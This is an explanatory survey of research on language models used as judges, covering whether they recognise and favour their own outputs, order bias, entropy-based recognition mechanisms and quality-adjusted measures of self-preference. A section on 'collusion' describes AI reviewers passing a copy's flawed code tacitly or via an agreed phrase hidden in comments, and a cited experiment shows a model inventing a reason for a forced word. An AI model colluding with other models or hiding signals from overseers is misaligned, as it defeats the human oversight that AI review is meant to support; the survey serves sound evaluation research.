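# Self-recognition, self-preference and collusion among language models that judge each other

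## What do self-recognition, self-preference and collusion mean for AI judges?

An AI judge is a large language model used to compare, score or check work. The model that wrote the work is the generator, and it may be the same model as the judge. Developers use judges to rank models on benchmarks, criticise drafts that a model then revises, and supply the reward signal in training. It therefore matters whether a judge can recognise its own text (self-recognition), whether it rates its own text above other text (self-preference), and whether judges might pass one another's bad work (loosely called collusion).

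The main reason for using AI judges is cost. An open-ended question has no single right answer that a program could match, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that older automatic measures, which compare an answer with a reference text, work badly on such questions. People can judge the answers, but they are slow. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 clinical questions, and the same eight models then scored and ranked every answer. A physician spending five minutes on each of the resulting 39,680 readings would need about 3,300 hours. Commercial use followed the same logic. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft uses OpenAI's GPT models to assess how relevant Bing's search results are.

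AI judges also agree with people fairly well. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 and human experts picked the same winner in 85% of comparisons where neither declared a tie, while two humans agreed in 81%. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice.

### One answer, judged three ways

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) illustrate the formats with a short example in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. A user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explains that, as a language model, it cannot see the objects around the user, and then lists ten items, while GPT-3.5-Turbo lists ten items straight away.

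In pairwise comparison, the judge reads the request and two answers, labelled A and B, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The human rater and GPT-3.5-Turbo both preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's list, while GPT-4 preferred its own.

In direct scoring, the judge rates GPT-4's answer, say from 1 to 10, without comparing it to another answer. The judge might give it an 8, deducting points for the needless preamble.

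A rubric is a set of yes-or-no criteria written beforehand. Suppose one requires that the answer name at least five items, that every item be commonly blue, and that the answer start without a disclaimer. GPT-4's answer meets the first two criteria but fails the third. It would have received full marks if the rubric's author hadn't thought of disclaimers.

Each format has drawbacks. Pairwise comparison requires many judgments, since eight models make 28 pairs for every question. Direct scoring needs only one call per answer, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss subtle differences, and that scores may shift when the developer changes the judge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that a rubric needs neither a second answer for comparison nor a numerical scale. But it needs criteria, and HealthBench,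 a medical benchmark, has 48,562 of them for 5,000 test cases.

Giving a judge a reference answer can also help, even when the judge knows the subject. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade mathematics, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem first and put its solution into the prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

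### Reading the verdict, in both orders

A verdict is ordinary generated text. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. An experimenter who looks only at the letter that the judge prints learns which answer won. The probabilities behind the letter also show by how much. Wataoka and colleagues compute

score(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)),

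where p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" at the point where the verdict falls. If the judge puts 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B, with the rest scattered over other tokens, A scores 0.75. A mild lean towards one's own text can show up here without ever changing the winner.

The same method works for direct scores. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) multiply each possible rating by its probability and add up the products. They did this because judges print whole numbers even when told to use decimals, and one rating, such as 3 out of 5, often dominates, so different texts tie. In an example from *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a judge scoring from 0 to 100 puts 60% probability on "30" and 40% on "40", which gives a score of 34. Some developers do not release token probabilities. Liu and colleagues could not get them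 for GPT-4, so they ran the judge 20 times and estimated the probabilities from how often each rating appeared.

Pairwise comparison is also subject to order bias, meaning that the judge may choose an answer because of its place in the prompt. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and judged whichever came first to be more detailed. In a larger test, they gave three judges pairs of very similar answers and swapped the order. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%.

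Position bias can look like self-preference if it isn't corrected. Suppose a judge always gives 0.9 to the first answer and 0.1 to the second. If the experimenter always puts the judge's own answer first, the judge seems to strongly prefer its own answers. If the experimenter tests both orders, the judge's own answer averages 0.5, and the apparent self-preference disappears.

Averaging is one way to combine the two runs. Zheng and colleagues use a stricter rule for whole verdicts. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and anything else counts as a tie. Pombal and colleagues also count an answer as the winner if it wins one run and ties the other. These choices affect how many close cases stay in the data.

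It is unclear how much of this problem remains in current models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that order bias has almost disappeared from this year's language-model judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) shows judges each pair of answers in both orders and measures the bias as how far the first answer's share of wins is from 0.5. The bias ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. In *Tampered ML* (2026), however, judges compare a machine-learning study with a version that contains a planted flaw, and even capable models often pick the sound study in only one of the two orders.

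Difficulty probably explains part of the disagreement, since order can affect the verdict more when the judge is unsure. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) offers some support. Across its four judges, verdicts that survived a swap agreed with the reference answer 60–69% of the time, while verdicts that flipped agreed only 47–51% of the time, which is about chance. Some flips aren't caused by order, though. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), judges changed some verdicts when given the identical prompt again, even with randomness set to its minimum. Showing both orders is still the sensible default, but a careful study would also repeat each order.

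### Recognition, preference and perplexity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define self-recognition as a model's ability to distinguish its own outputs from texts by other models or people, and self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over such texts. "Self" here means only that the same underlying model produced the text and the verdict, possibly under quite different prompts. Neither definition requires the model to have any notion of itself. An experimenter can test for both behaviours on the same pair of texts by asking the model in one run which is better and in another which it wrote.

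Self-recognition and self-preference can each occur without the other. A judge that rates plain lists highly and also writes them will tend to favour its own answers, even if it guesses at random when asked who wrote them. A judge might also recognise its own answer by an opening phrase it often uses and still rate the other answer higher.

Self-preference is not necessarily a fault. If GPT-4 prefers its own answers in 70% of comparisons, and reliable human raters prefer them equally often, then GPT-4 is right about them. Definitions vary, and Pombal and colleagues use the term only for unjust favour. Harmful self-preference means favouring one's own output when it is wrong or worse, as when a judge approves its own code although the code fails a test. Family preference is extra favour for output by models from the judge's own developer or model line.

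Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges favour text that has low perplexity for them, whoever wrote it. This could explain self-preference without self-recognition. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model. After "She spread butter on her", a model will give "toast" a much higher probability than "violin", so the sentence that ends in "toast" has lower perplexity. To calculate perplexity, one averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token, reverses the sign and exponentiates. A model that gave every token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Models usually write by picking tokens to which they assign high probability, so their own text tends to have low perplexity for them.

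### The MT-Bench observation

Zheng and colleagues were among the first to report signs of self-preference. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, consists of 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and AI judges and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the humans gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The team called the possible effect self-enhancement bias, a term from social psychology, but said their data could not establish it.

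Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether judges were biased towards their own answers, partly because the numbers were small. Comparing the judges with human raters also could not settle the question. A judge may differ from the raters because it has a general taste, perhaps for detail, that its own answers happen to satisfy. The judges in the study also favoured certain other models, which fits that explanation. Or the judge may have seen merits that the raters missed. When the team showed raters GPT-4's reasoning in cases of disagreement, the raters found it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their own choice 34% of the time. Isolating the effect of authorship would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and the team saw no easy way to do that.

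Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with summaries of news articles. Their GPT-4 judge scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above those by freelance writers, even when human raters preferred the writers' summaries. But the human raters barely agreed with each other (their agreement coefficient was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so there was no firm standard for which summaries were better.

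Later studies found ways around the rewriting problem. Ansari and colleagues leave the answer unchanged and compare how different judges rank it. Suppose a model ranks its own answer second, and seven outside judges rank it fourth on average. The answer's quality cannot explain the gap, because every judge ranked the same answer. All eight judges favoured their own answers by this measure. A model may still favour its answer because the answer suits its taste, not because the model wrote it. Separating these explanations takes a different kind of experiment.

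### Three things called collusion

Suppose a model writes a software patch with a security hole, and three other instances of the same model review the patch and approve it. This could happen in at least three different ways.

The reviewers may have missed the hole because they share the blind spot that led the author to leave it there. This is correlated leniency, which involves no coordination. The reviewers would have missed the same hole in a stranger's patch. Dietz and colleagues describe a related problem, the loss of varied opinion when all judges think alike. Models from different companies can share a blind spot. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in other words, and both GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, against 8.7% for GPT-4. The two weaker judges were each wrong on 21 of the 23 answers, so they were both wrong on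 at least 19. A majority vote among the three judges would have been wrong on those 19 too, although GPT-4 caught nearly all of the padding. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes the general point that panels of judges and reversed orders do not remove biases that the judges share. Correlated leniency therefore raises the questions of how much different judges' errors overlap and how different two models must be for a second opinion to be worth having.

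In tacit coordination, the reviewers can see the hole and would report it in a stranger's patch. They let it pass here, without communicating, because each takes the author to be a copy of itself or expects copies to treat its own work the same way. This requires a judge to have some evidence of who the author is, from style or a label, and to change its verdict based on that evidence. The favouritism also has to be mutual. Self-preference alone does not meet that condition, since a judge can overrate its own text without expecting anything of other judges. The questions here are whether verdicts change when only the apparent author changes, and whether models treat copies of themselves differently from other systems.

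Deliberate coordination involves communication. The model that writes the code might put an agreed phrase in a comment, and the reviewing models would then approve any code that contains it. Removing the author's name is an obvious precaution against tacit coordination, but it would not help here because the signal is in the code itself. Assessing the risk requires knowing whether the models have a channel, whether they would use it against the people who rely on them, and whether an overseer could notice. Scores alone are poor evidence on these questions. An investigator would need the messages, or a signal that predicts approval better than the quality of the code does.

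## Can language models recognise their own text, and by what means?

Language models can sometimes tell their own text from other text. Reported accuracy ranges from chance to about 90%, depending on the model, the texts it must distinguish from its own, and how the experimenter asks the question.

Where the text appears also matters. An AI judge usually reads an answer inside a prompt, with nothing marking it as the judge's own, and most tests of self-recognition present text this way. A model can also read text in its own turn, the part of a conversation that holds its replies. There it may have more evidence, because it can still draw on its internal state from before it replied.

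### Tests on news summaries

Panickssery and colleagues tested three models that are now several generations old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters. Each model summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include a human-written summary of every article. The team standardised punctuation and opening capitals so that formatting would not reveal which summaries were human-written.

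In the paired test, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each had to identify which of two summaries of an article it had written. The other summary was by a person or another model, and the prompt did not say which. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time across all the alternatives (chance is 50%). All three models did best when the other summary was by a person. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of either GPT model, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own from GPT-4's. GPT-4 did not reject Llama 2's summaries more easily than GPT-3.5's, although the researchers had expected this because GPT-3.5 is more closely related to GPT-4.

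The order of the summaries had a large effect. Across questions about authorship and quality, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of pairs when the summaries swapped places, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Averaging Llama 2's results over the two orders therefore leaves only small differences in confidence to measure. When the team discarded every pair with a reversal, they still found some self-recognition, but the results from the two datasets agreed less well.

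In the single-text test, a model saw one summary and answered yes or no to whether it had written it. All three models did worse without a second text to compare, and only GPT-4 could distinguish authors to any useful degree. GPT-4 was also very reluctant to claim any summary, including its own, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 leaned towards yes. GPT-4's skill could still be detected by comparing its confidence across texts. For example, if it gives a 4% chance that it wrote its own summary and a 2% chance that it wrote Llama 2's, it would answer no both times. But its own summary gets 4/(4 + 2), or two-thirds, of the combined confidence, which counts in favour of recognition.

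These results do not hold consistently for other kinds of text. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier paired test by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) that used ten-sentence fables. In that test, GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4, which scored below 50%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored above 90% on the summaries after further training on 500 examples, so a lack of clues in the text does not fully explain poor scores.

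### Later tests with more models

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, and concluded that the models consistently fail at self-recognition. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to 20 prompts for creative writing, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length.

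In one task, each model answered yes or no to whether it had written a given text. Each model had written only a tenth of the texts, so always answering no would score 90%, and no model beat that. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones, although longer texts should offer more stylistic evidence. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed to have written a text, while GLM 4.5 claimed nearly half of the texts and Gemini claimed most of the longer ones.

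In the other task, the model had to name the writer from a list of all ten models. Overall accuracy was between 10% and 11% at both lengths, against 10% for guessing. GPT or Claude models were named in 94.0% of answers on shorter texts and 97.7% on longer ones, though they had written only 40% of the texts. Only five models ever named themselves on the shorter texts, and only four on the longer ones. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it would have been right about all of its own texts even if it could not recognise any of them.

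The models' written reasoning suggests that they based these answers on a ranking by prestige. They tended to treat GPT and Claude, and sometimes Gemini, as the best models and to credit them with good text. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5" because, it reasoned, OpenAI had not released it yet. Ignorance of the candidates does not seem to explain the answers, since most models could place the major families when Bai and colleagues asked them about one another, although few knew GLM. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reached its answer, but here it matches the pattern of answers.

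Davidson and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar view in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, that a model asked to pick its own answer from several picks the one it considers best. This can look like self-recognition in a strong model, which would often be right because its answers usually are the best. A weak model would fail against stronger ones. This fits Llama 2's failure against the GPT models. It fits GPT-4's results less well, because GPT-4 should then have found Llama 2's summaries the easiest to reject.

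*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) uses a task that is easier in one respect, adapted from the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024), which had mixed results. A model continues a text from its first 128 characters. It then sees its continuation alongside the original human one, with the writers labelled Entity 1 and Entity 2, and says which entity it is. In a variant, it sees one labelled pair and has to match two new texts to the same two writers. Guessing gives 50% in both versions, and three people in a pilot study got every question right.

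Li and colleagues tested 18 models on self-recognition and 14 other functions, and report that nearly all the models beat chance across the set. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 on every function. But the other text in each self-recognition pair is always by a person, so a model that knows it is an AI and can spot AI writing could pass without being able to tell its own work from another model's. The variant requires even less, since a model can match texts by style without knowing which writer it is. The newest models in the benchmark date from August 2025, so it doesn't show how well today's models would do.

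### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how readily models answer yes. A hypothetical model that claims 60% of its own texts and 30% of everyone else's has some ability to recognise its work, but the test used by Bai and colleagues would make it look worse than a model with none. The table compares it with two models that ignore the text. F1 combines the share of a model's claims that are correct with the share of its own texts that it claims. The last column gives the expected result in a paired test if the model picks the text it would have claimed and chooses at random when it would have claimed both or neither.

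| Hypothetical model | Accuracy when 10% of texts are its own | F1 | Accuracy in a paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers no | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers yes | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| Claims 60% of its own texts, 30% of others | 69% | 28% | 65% |

All ten models in the study had F1 scores below 30%. These scores rule out strong recognition through yes-or-no answers, but not a modest ability like the one the paired test detected in GPT-4. If a model always answers no, its answers can't show whether it is able to detect its own text. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it should not claim authorship without being certain. That is a rule about how to answer, and it is little evidence of whether GPT-5 recognised the text. Confidence scores would help here, as they did with GPT-4.

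The texts that a model has to reject matter just as much. Human writing is usually the easiest to rule out. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 20 of its own one-sentence news summaries and 20 by people, and the model classified 90% of them correctly. On a slightly larger set, it gave a probability of roughly 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries. However, it was about as confident that it had written summaries by its base model, the version before training as an assistant. At least for this model, a yes seems to mean that it could have written the text. A judge that recognises text in this way could not reliably distinguish its own work from that of a closely related model.

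A model's score on a self-recognition test depends partly on how the question is asked. If the model has to pick its own text from a pair on the same subject, it may choose the better one because that looks more like its own. If it is shown a single text and asked whether it wrote it, its answer also depends on how readily it says yes in general. If it has to pick the author from a list of names, its answer also depends on its beliefs about which companies make good models. These influences can raise or lower the score while the ability to recognise a text stays the same. A convincing test would therefore use pairs of similar quality, include text by closely related models, show each pair in both orders and record the model's confidence.

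### Style and predictability

A model that recognises finished text as its own must rely on cues in the text, possibly its style. Models tend to repeat certain phrases, and GPT-5's reasoning included the remark that Claude often writes "not merely X but Y". A model might learn its own habits in the same way, from descriptions of them or from text it produced.

Another possibility is that the model registers how easily it can predict the text, since its own text tends to have low perplexity for it. A related measure is entropy. Perplexity depends on the tokens that actually came, while entropy depends on how uncertain the model was before each one:

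H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token and the sum runs over all of them. If four tokens are equally likely, H is about 1.39 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). If one token is certain, H is 0.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models are less uncertain when they read their own text. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read its own and four other models' answers to 20 prompts. They presented each answer in Llama's turn, in the user's turn and as plain text outside any conversation. The first arrangement imitates a model rereading its own reply, while the other two are closer to what a judge sees. In all three, entropy was lowest on Llama's own answers, and the gap was largest when the answers appeared in Llama's turn.

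G. and Lindsey had five models read one another's answers, with each answer placed in the reading model's own turn. Every model had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's, so the result can't be explained by one model, such as Llama, writing answers that are easier for any reader to predict. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion.

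The effect seems to come from post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a base model into an assistant. Llama's base version did not show it. G. and Lindsey then tested OLMo-3, whose developer has released versions from several stages of training. After training on example answers, OLMo-3 was less uncertain about its own text, but only when the text appeared in its own turn. Training on preferences between answers extended the effect to the user's turn and to plain text, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers strengthened it further. Neither of the first two stages requires a model to train on its own output, so the effect can arise without such training. G. and Lindsey do not have a full explanation for this.

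They did find part of the mechanism. They gave a model a fixed context, added one token and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The token's surprise, S, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given it. When a model samples from its own predictions, S equals H on average. Across many contexts and tokens, the proportional change in entropy roughly followed

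ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β.

A model becomes less certain about what follows after a token that is more surprising than expected, and more certain after one that is less surprising. The sensitivity a was similar in base and post-trained models. The constant β was close to zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative inside a conversation, where entropy falls even when the next token is exactly as surprising as expected. A model therefore tends to become steadily more certain as it reads its own reply, while another writer's unexpected choices make it less certain again.

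To test whether surprise causes these changes, G. and Lindsey located the pattern of internal activity that tracks surprise and altered it directly. Entropy rose when they shifted the pattern towards high surprise and fell when they shifted it towards low surprise. They used simple prompts and models well behind the frontier, and they do not know how the effect behaves in long agent tasks, where a model's own words alternate with documents and tool output.

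### From familiarity to a claim of authorship

A model's lower entropy on its own text is recognition only in a weak sense. An outside observer could use it to guess which model wrote a text, but the model might not use it when asked who wrote the text. Low entropy alone is not enough for a model to identify a text as its own. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has very low entropy on well-known texts such as the Declaration of Independence because it has memorised them, but G. found that it still gives a probability near zero that it wrote them.

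Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) studied explicit claims of authorship in a smaller model, Llama3-8b-Instruct. According to G. and Lindsey's summary, perplexity was a poor predictor of which texts the model claimed. Ackerman and Panickssery instead found a direction in the model's residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and updates. A direction is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. Adding this pattern made the model more likely to claim a text, and subtracting it made the model more likely to disown one.

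Steering a claim in this way shows that the direction affects the answer, but not how the model works out whether the claim is true. The direction might carry the result of a comparison made elsewhere, or a general tendency to claim text as its own. G. notes that Ackerman and Panickssery ruled out some stylistic cues but did not establish how the model identifies its own text.

G. had the same difficulty with a direction related to entropy in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which he changed in the first 29 of the model's 80 layers. Changing it one way made the model identify nearly every summary as its own, and changing it the other way made it identify almost none. In the first case, the probability was about 0.99 both for the model's own summaries and for those written by people. The change affects how likely the model is to identify any text as its own, and at either extreme the model can no longer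 tell the texts apart.

The effect also depended on where he intervened. Changing only the tokens before the summary raised the probability of claiming a human summary from 0.16 to as much as 0.71. Changing only the summary's own tokens, in either direction, made the model deny writing its own summaries but never made it claim human ones. G. takes this to mean that the model uses several partly overlapping signals, including a running average of uncertainty over the preceding text. He also found that the model is good at naming famous human authors from short extracts, and that this ability seems to share features with self-recognition, so a model may recognise its own writing in much the same way as it recognises a famous author's.

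### Recognition across personas

If a model recognises its own text by its style, instructions that change its style should also change which texts it identifies as its own. G. tested this by giving Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 22 personas, such as a librarian, a professor, a pirate and a dragon. Under each persona, the model summarised 30 news articles in one sentence each. G. then showed the model the summaries, both under each persona and as the ordinary Assistant with no persona, and asked whether it had written them.

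As the Assistant, it gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 that it had written the pirate's, although the same model had written both. The difference in entropy predicted these answers well. For each persona p, G. calculated

H(Assistant reading p's text) − H(p reading p's text).

A large gap means that the persona's text is much easier for the persona to predict than for the Assistant. The larger the gap, the less the Assistant claimed the text as its own (a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 personas).

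The same formula failed for the more theatrical characters. Their claims were often lopsided. As a pirate, the model gave a probability of 0.97 that it had written the dragon's summaries, but as a dragon it gave only 0.30 for the pirate's. A different comparison predicted their answers better:

H(Assistant reading the text) − H(current persona reading the text).

When playing a pirate, the model tends to claim as its own any text that suits a pirate better than it suits the Assistant, including the dragon's prose. G. tried 22 other reference points in place of the Assistant, and the Assistant remained among the three best for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. He suggests that the model compares the hypothesis that its current persona wrote the text with the hypothesis that the Assistant did.

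This explanation is tentative because the evidence consists of correlations in one model, and G. found no similar reference point for the Assistant's own judgments, which matter most for AI judges. The study does suggest that an ordinary judging prompt would change recognition only slightly. The model treated text by the professor, the academic and the librarian much like the Assistant's, and the role of a careful examiner is probably closer to those roles than to that of a pirate.

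### Text inserted into the model's own turn

Prefilling allows a different kind of test, within the model's own turn. A developer writes the beginning of a reply and has the model continue it. The model can then say whether it wrote that beginning, possibly by comparing it with what it was about to write.

Post-trained models often settle on a topic before their first word. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct open-ended requests, such as thinking of a food and explaining why it is interesting. Across 50 attempts at each request, it chose from far fewer topics than the base model. They then inserted an opening on a particular topic, such as "Haggis is", and asked the model whether someone had prefilled its answer. For five kinds of topic, including foods and sports, it detected the insertion, giving the correct verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

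G. and Lindsey next changed the model's record of the request. When a model reads a prompt, it stores numbers for each token that it uses in later steps. They replaced the numbers for the open request with those for a specific one, such as a request to describe haggis. The inserted opening now fitted the stored request, and the probability that the model reported an insertion fell below 0.01 in four cases and to 0.16 in the fifth. They could also make the model report an insertion that had never happened, by letting it choose a food freely and then storing the request about haggis. They produced such false reports in all eight kinds of topic they tried.

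The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. The model must therefore make the comparison when it reports, without having flagged the insertion earlier. G. and Lindsey also separated the part of the change that involved their measures of entropy and surprise from the rest. Changing that part alone did not alter the verdict, while changing the rest had the full effect. Explicit reports of inserted text therefore rely on a different mechanism from the fall in uncertainty. This may also explain why perplexity predicted claims of authorship poorly in the smaller Llama, although those claims were about finished text and may rely on yet another mechanism.

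Claude models similarly rely on earlier intentions. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. He then repeated the exchange and added the internal pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced word. This time the model accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why it had come to mind.

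The timing and content of the change both mattered across the 50 combinations of sentence and word that Lindsey tried. Adding the pattern during the later question did not have a similar effect, and he used patterns for unrelated words to check that not just any disturbance would produce the effect. The model thus seems to use what it was representing before it replied, though it could also partly recompute what it would have said. Among Claude models, the effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable, and altering a model's internal activity is far from normal use.

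An AI judge that receives an answer in a new prompt cannot use this method, because the internal state that produced the answer belongs to another run of the model. The judge has to rely on style, predictability and its guesses about who writes well. Recognition by intention could matter when a model reviews its own reply within the same conversation, but it is more common for writing and judging to happen in separate runs.

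## How much do judges favour their own answers once quality is accounted for?

Many judges still favour their own answers after researchers account for quality, but the preference is much smaller than in the raw votes, and on some tasks it disappears.

How often a judge votes for its own answers is a poor measure of bias, because those answers may be better or worse than the others. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the eight judges together also gave it the best average rank and put its answer first in 69.3% of their rankings. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of its competitors, but it may still have favoured itself, because the other judges ranked the same answers even lower.

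### Earned and unearned votes

To separate merit from favour, researchers need an independent verdict on which answer is better. It can come from an answer key, a program that tests code, or a panel of other judges. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define a judge's bias as its average vote for its own answers minus its accuracy. Accuracy here means the share of comparisons that the judge's own answers deserve to win. The bias then splits into two parts:

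bias = (1 − accuracy) × L − accuracy × (1 − W),

where L is the judge's average vote for its own answers when they should lose, and W is the same average when they should win. The first part is credit that the judge has not earned, and the second is credit that it has earned but fails to give itself.

Suppose a judge's answers should win 60 of 100 comparisons, with L at 0.5 and W at 0.9. The judge wrongly picks its own answer in 20 of the 40 comparisons it should lose and wrongly rejects it in 6 of the 60 it should win. It therefore picks its own answer 74 times instead of 60, and the formula gives 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14.

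The two parts can cancel. If L were 0.3 and W were 0.8, the bias would be 0.12 − 0.12 = 0, even though the judge would pick its own answer in 30% of the comparisons it should lose. Researchers who care about harmful self-preference therefore look at L directly.

But L can mislead too. A judge that picks at random has an L of 0.5, even though it ignores who wrote each answer. If its own answers should win only 20% of comparisons, its bias is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. A weak model that guesses can therefore look more biased than a strong model that does favour itself.

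### Questions with checkable answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems (MATH500), factual multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+), all of which have answers that can be checked objectively. Eleven open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models, including GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. To measure whether a preference was deserved, the team looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

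Models that did better on a task also judged answers to it more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. They also preferred their own answers more often, and those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on the mathematics problems, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time.

Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer more often when that answer was wrong and the other was right. It did so in 86% of these cases on mathematics and 73% on MMLU, compared with 55% and 52% across all pairs, including those in which both answers were right or both wrong.

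The 96.6% and the 86% are compatible because strong models seldom have the wrong answer. Suppose a model has the correct answer in 95 of 100 such pairs. If it votes for itself in all 95, and in 86% of the other five, then 95 of its roughly 99 votes for itself are deserved, or 96%. A judge that always voted for itself, without reading the answers, would score 95%. The share of deserved votes therefore depends mostly on how good the model's answers are, and is a poor measure of how carefully it judges them.

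The rate of harmful self-preference rose with a model's ability on mathematics and MMLU, though the pattern was weaker on code. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, and warn that strong judges might dismiss better answers from other models. Another possible explanation is that a strong model gets only hard questions wrong, and on those it might accept a wrong answer from any model.

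### Comparing one wrong answer with another

Roytburg and colleagues designed a baseline to test this. They take a question that the judge got wrong and a second model got right. The judge first votes between its own wrong answer and the right one. The team then swaps the judge's answer for a wrong answer by a third model and has the judge vote again. A judge that merely finds the question hard should support both wrong answers about equally. What matters is the excess:

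excess = vote for own wrong answer − vote for another model's wrong answer.

The votes are probabilities, averaged over both orders. If several other models also got the question wrong, the team averages over their answers. For open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that an outside judge preferred the second model's answer.

On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 62.0% and other models' wrong answers 42.7%. More than two-thirds of the apparent self-preference was therefore not specific to its own answers. The remaining 19.3 points are too large a difference to be due to chance, although they come from only 50 wrong answers.

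The team repeated four earlier studies in this way, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues. They conclude that only 10.4% of the self-preference measured over 37,448 pairs exceeds the baseline. The paper's abstract links the remaining 89.6% to the results that stay statistically significant, but its introduction and conclusion give it as the share that the baseline explains. The detailed results support the second reading. With the news summaries left out, the baseline reduces the rate by an average of 89.6% across 50 combinations of judge and dataset.

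Negative results offset positive ones in that average, which hides large differences between judges. With the summaries included, the excess is statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations and zero or negative in 21. Only two of the eleven judges have a significant excess on the mathematics problems, compared with seven on MMLU, where the excess grows with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rises steadily from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the largest. It is 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B and −12.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. Chen and colleagues' finding that stronger models show more harmful self-preference therefore still partly holds once the baseline is applied.

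Roytburg and colleagues also measured the entropy of the votes. Judges that were uncertain about their own wrong answers were similarly uncertain about other models' wrong answers (a correlation of 0.85). The team takes this as a sign that the difficulty of the question causes the uncertainty. This is weaker evidence than the baseline because the entropy of a two-way vote is the same at 30% as at 70%, so a judge could switch from favouring one answer to favouring the other without any change in entropy.

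### When the judge repeats its own mistake

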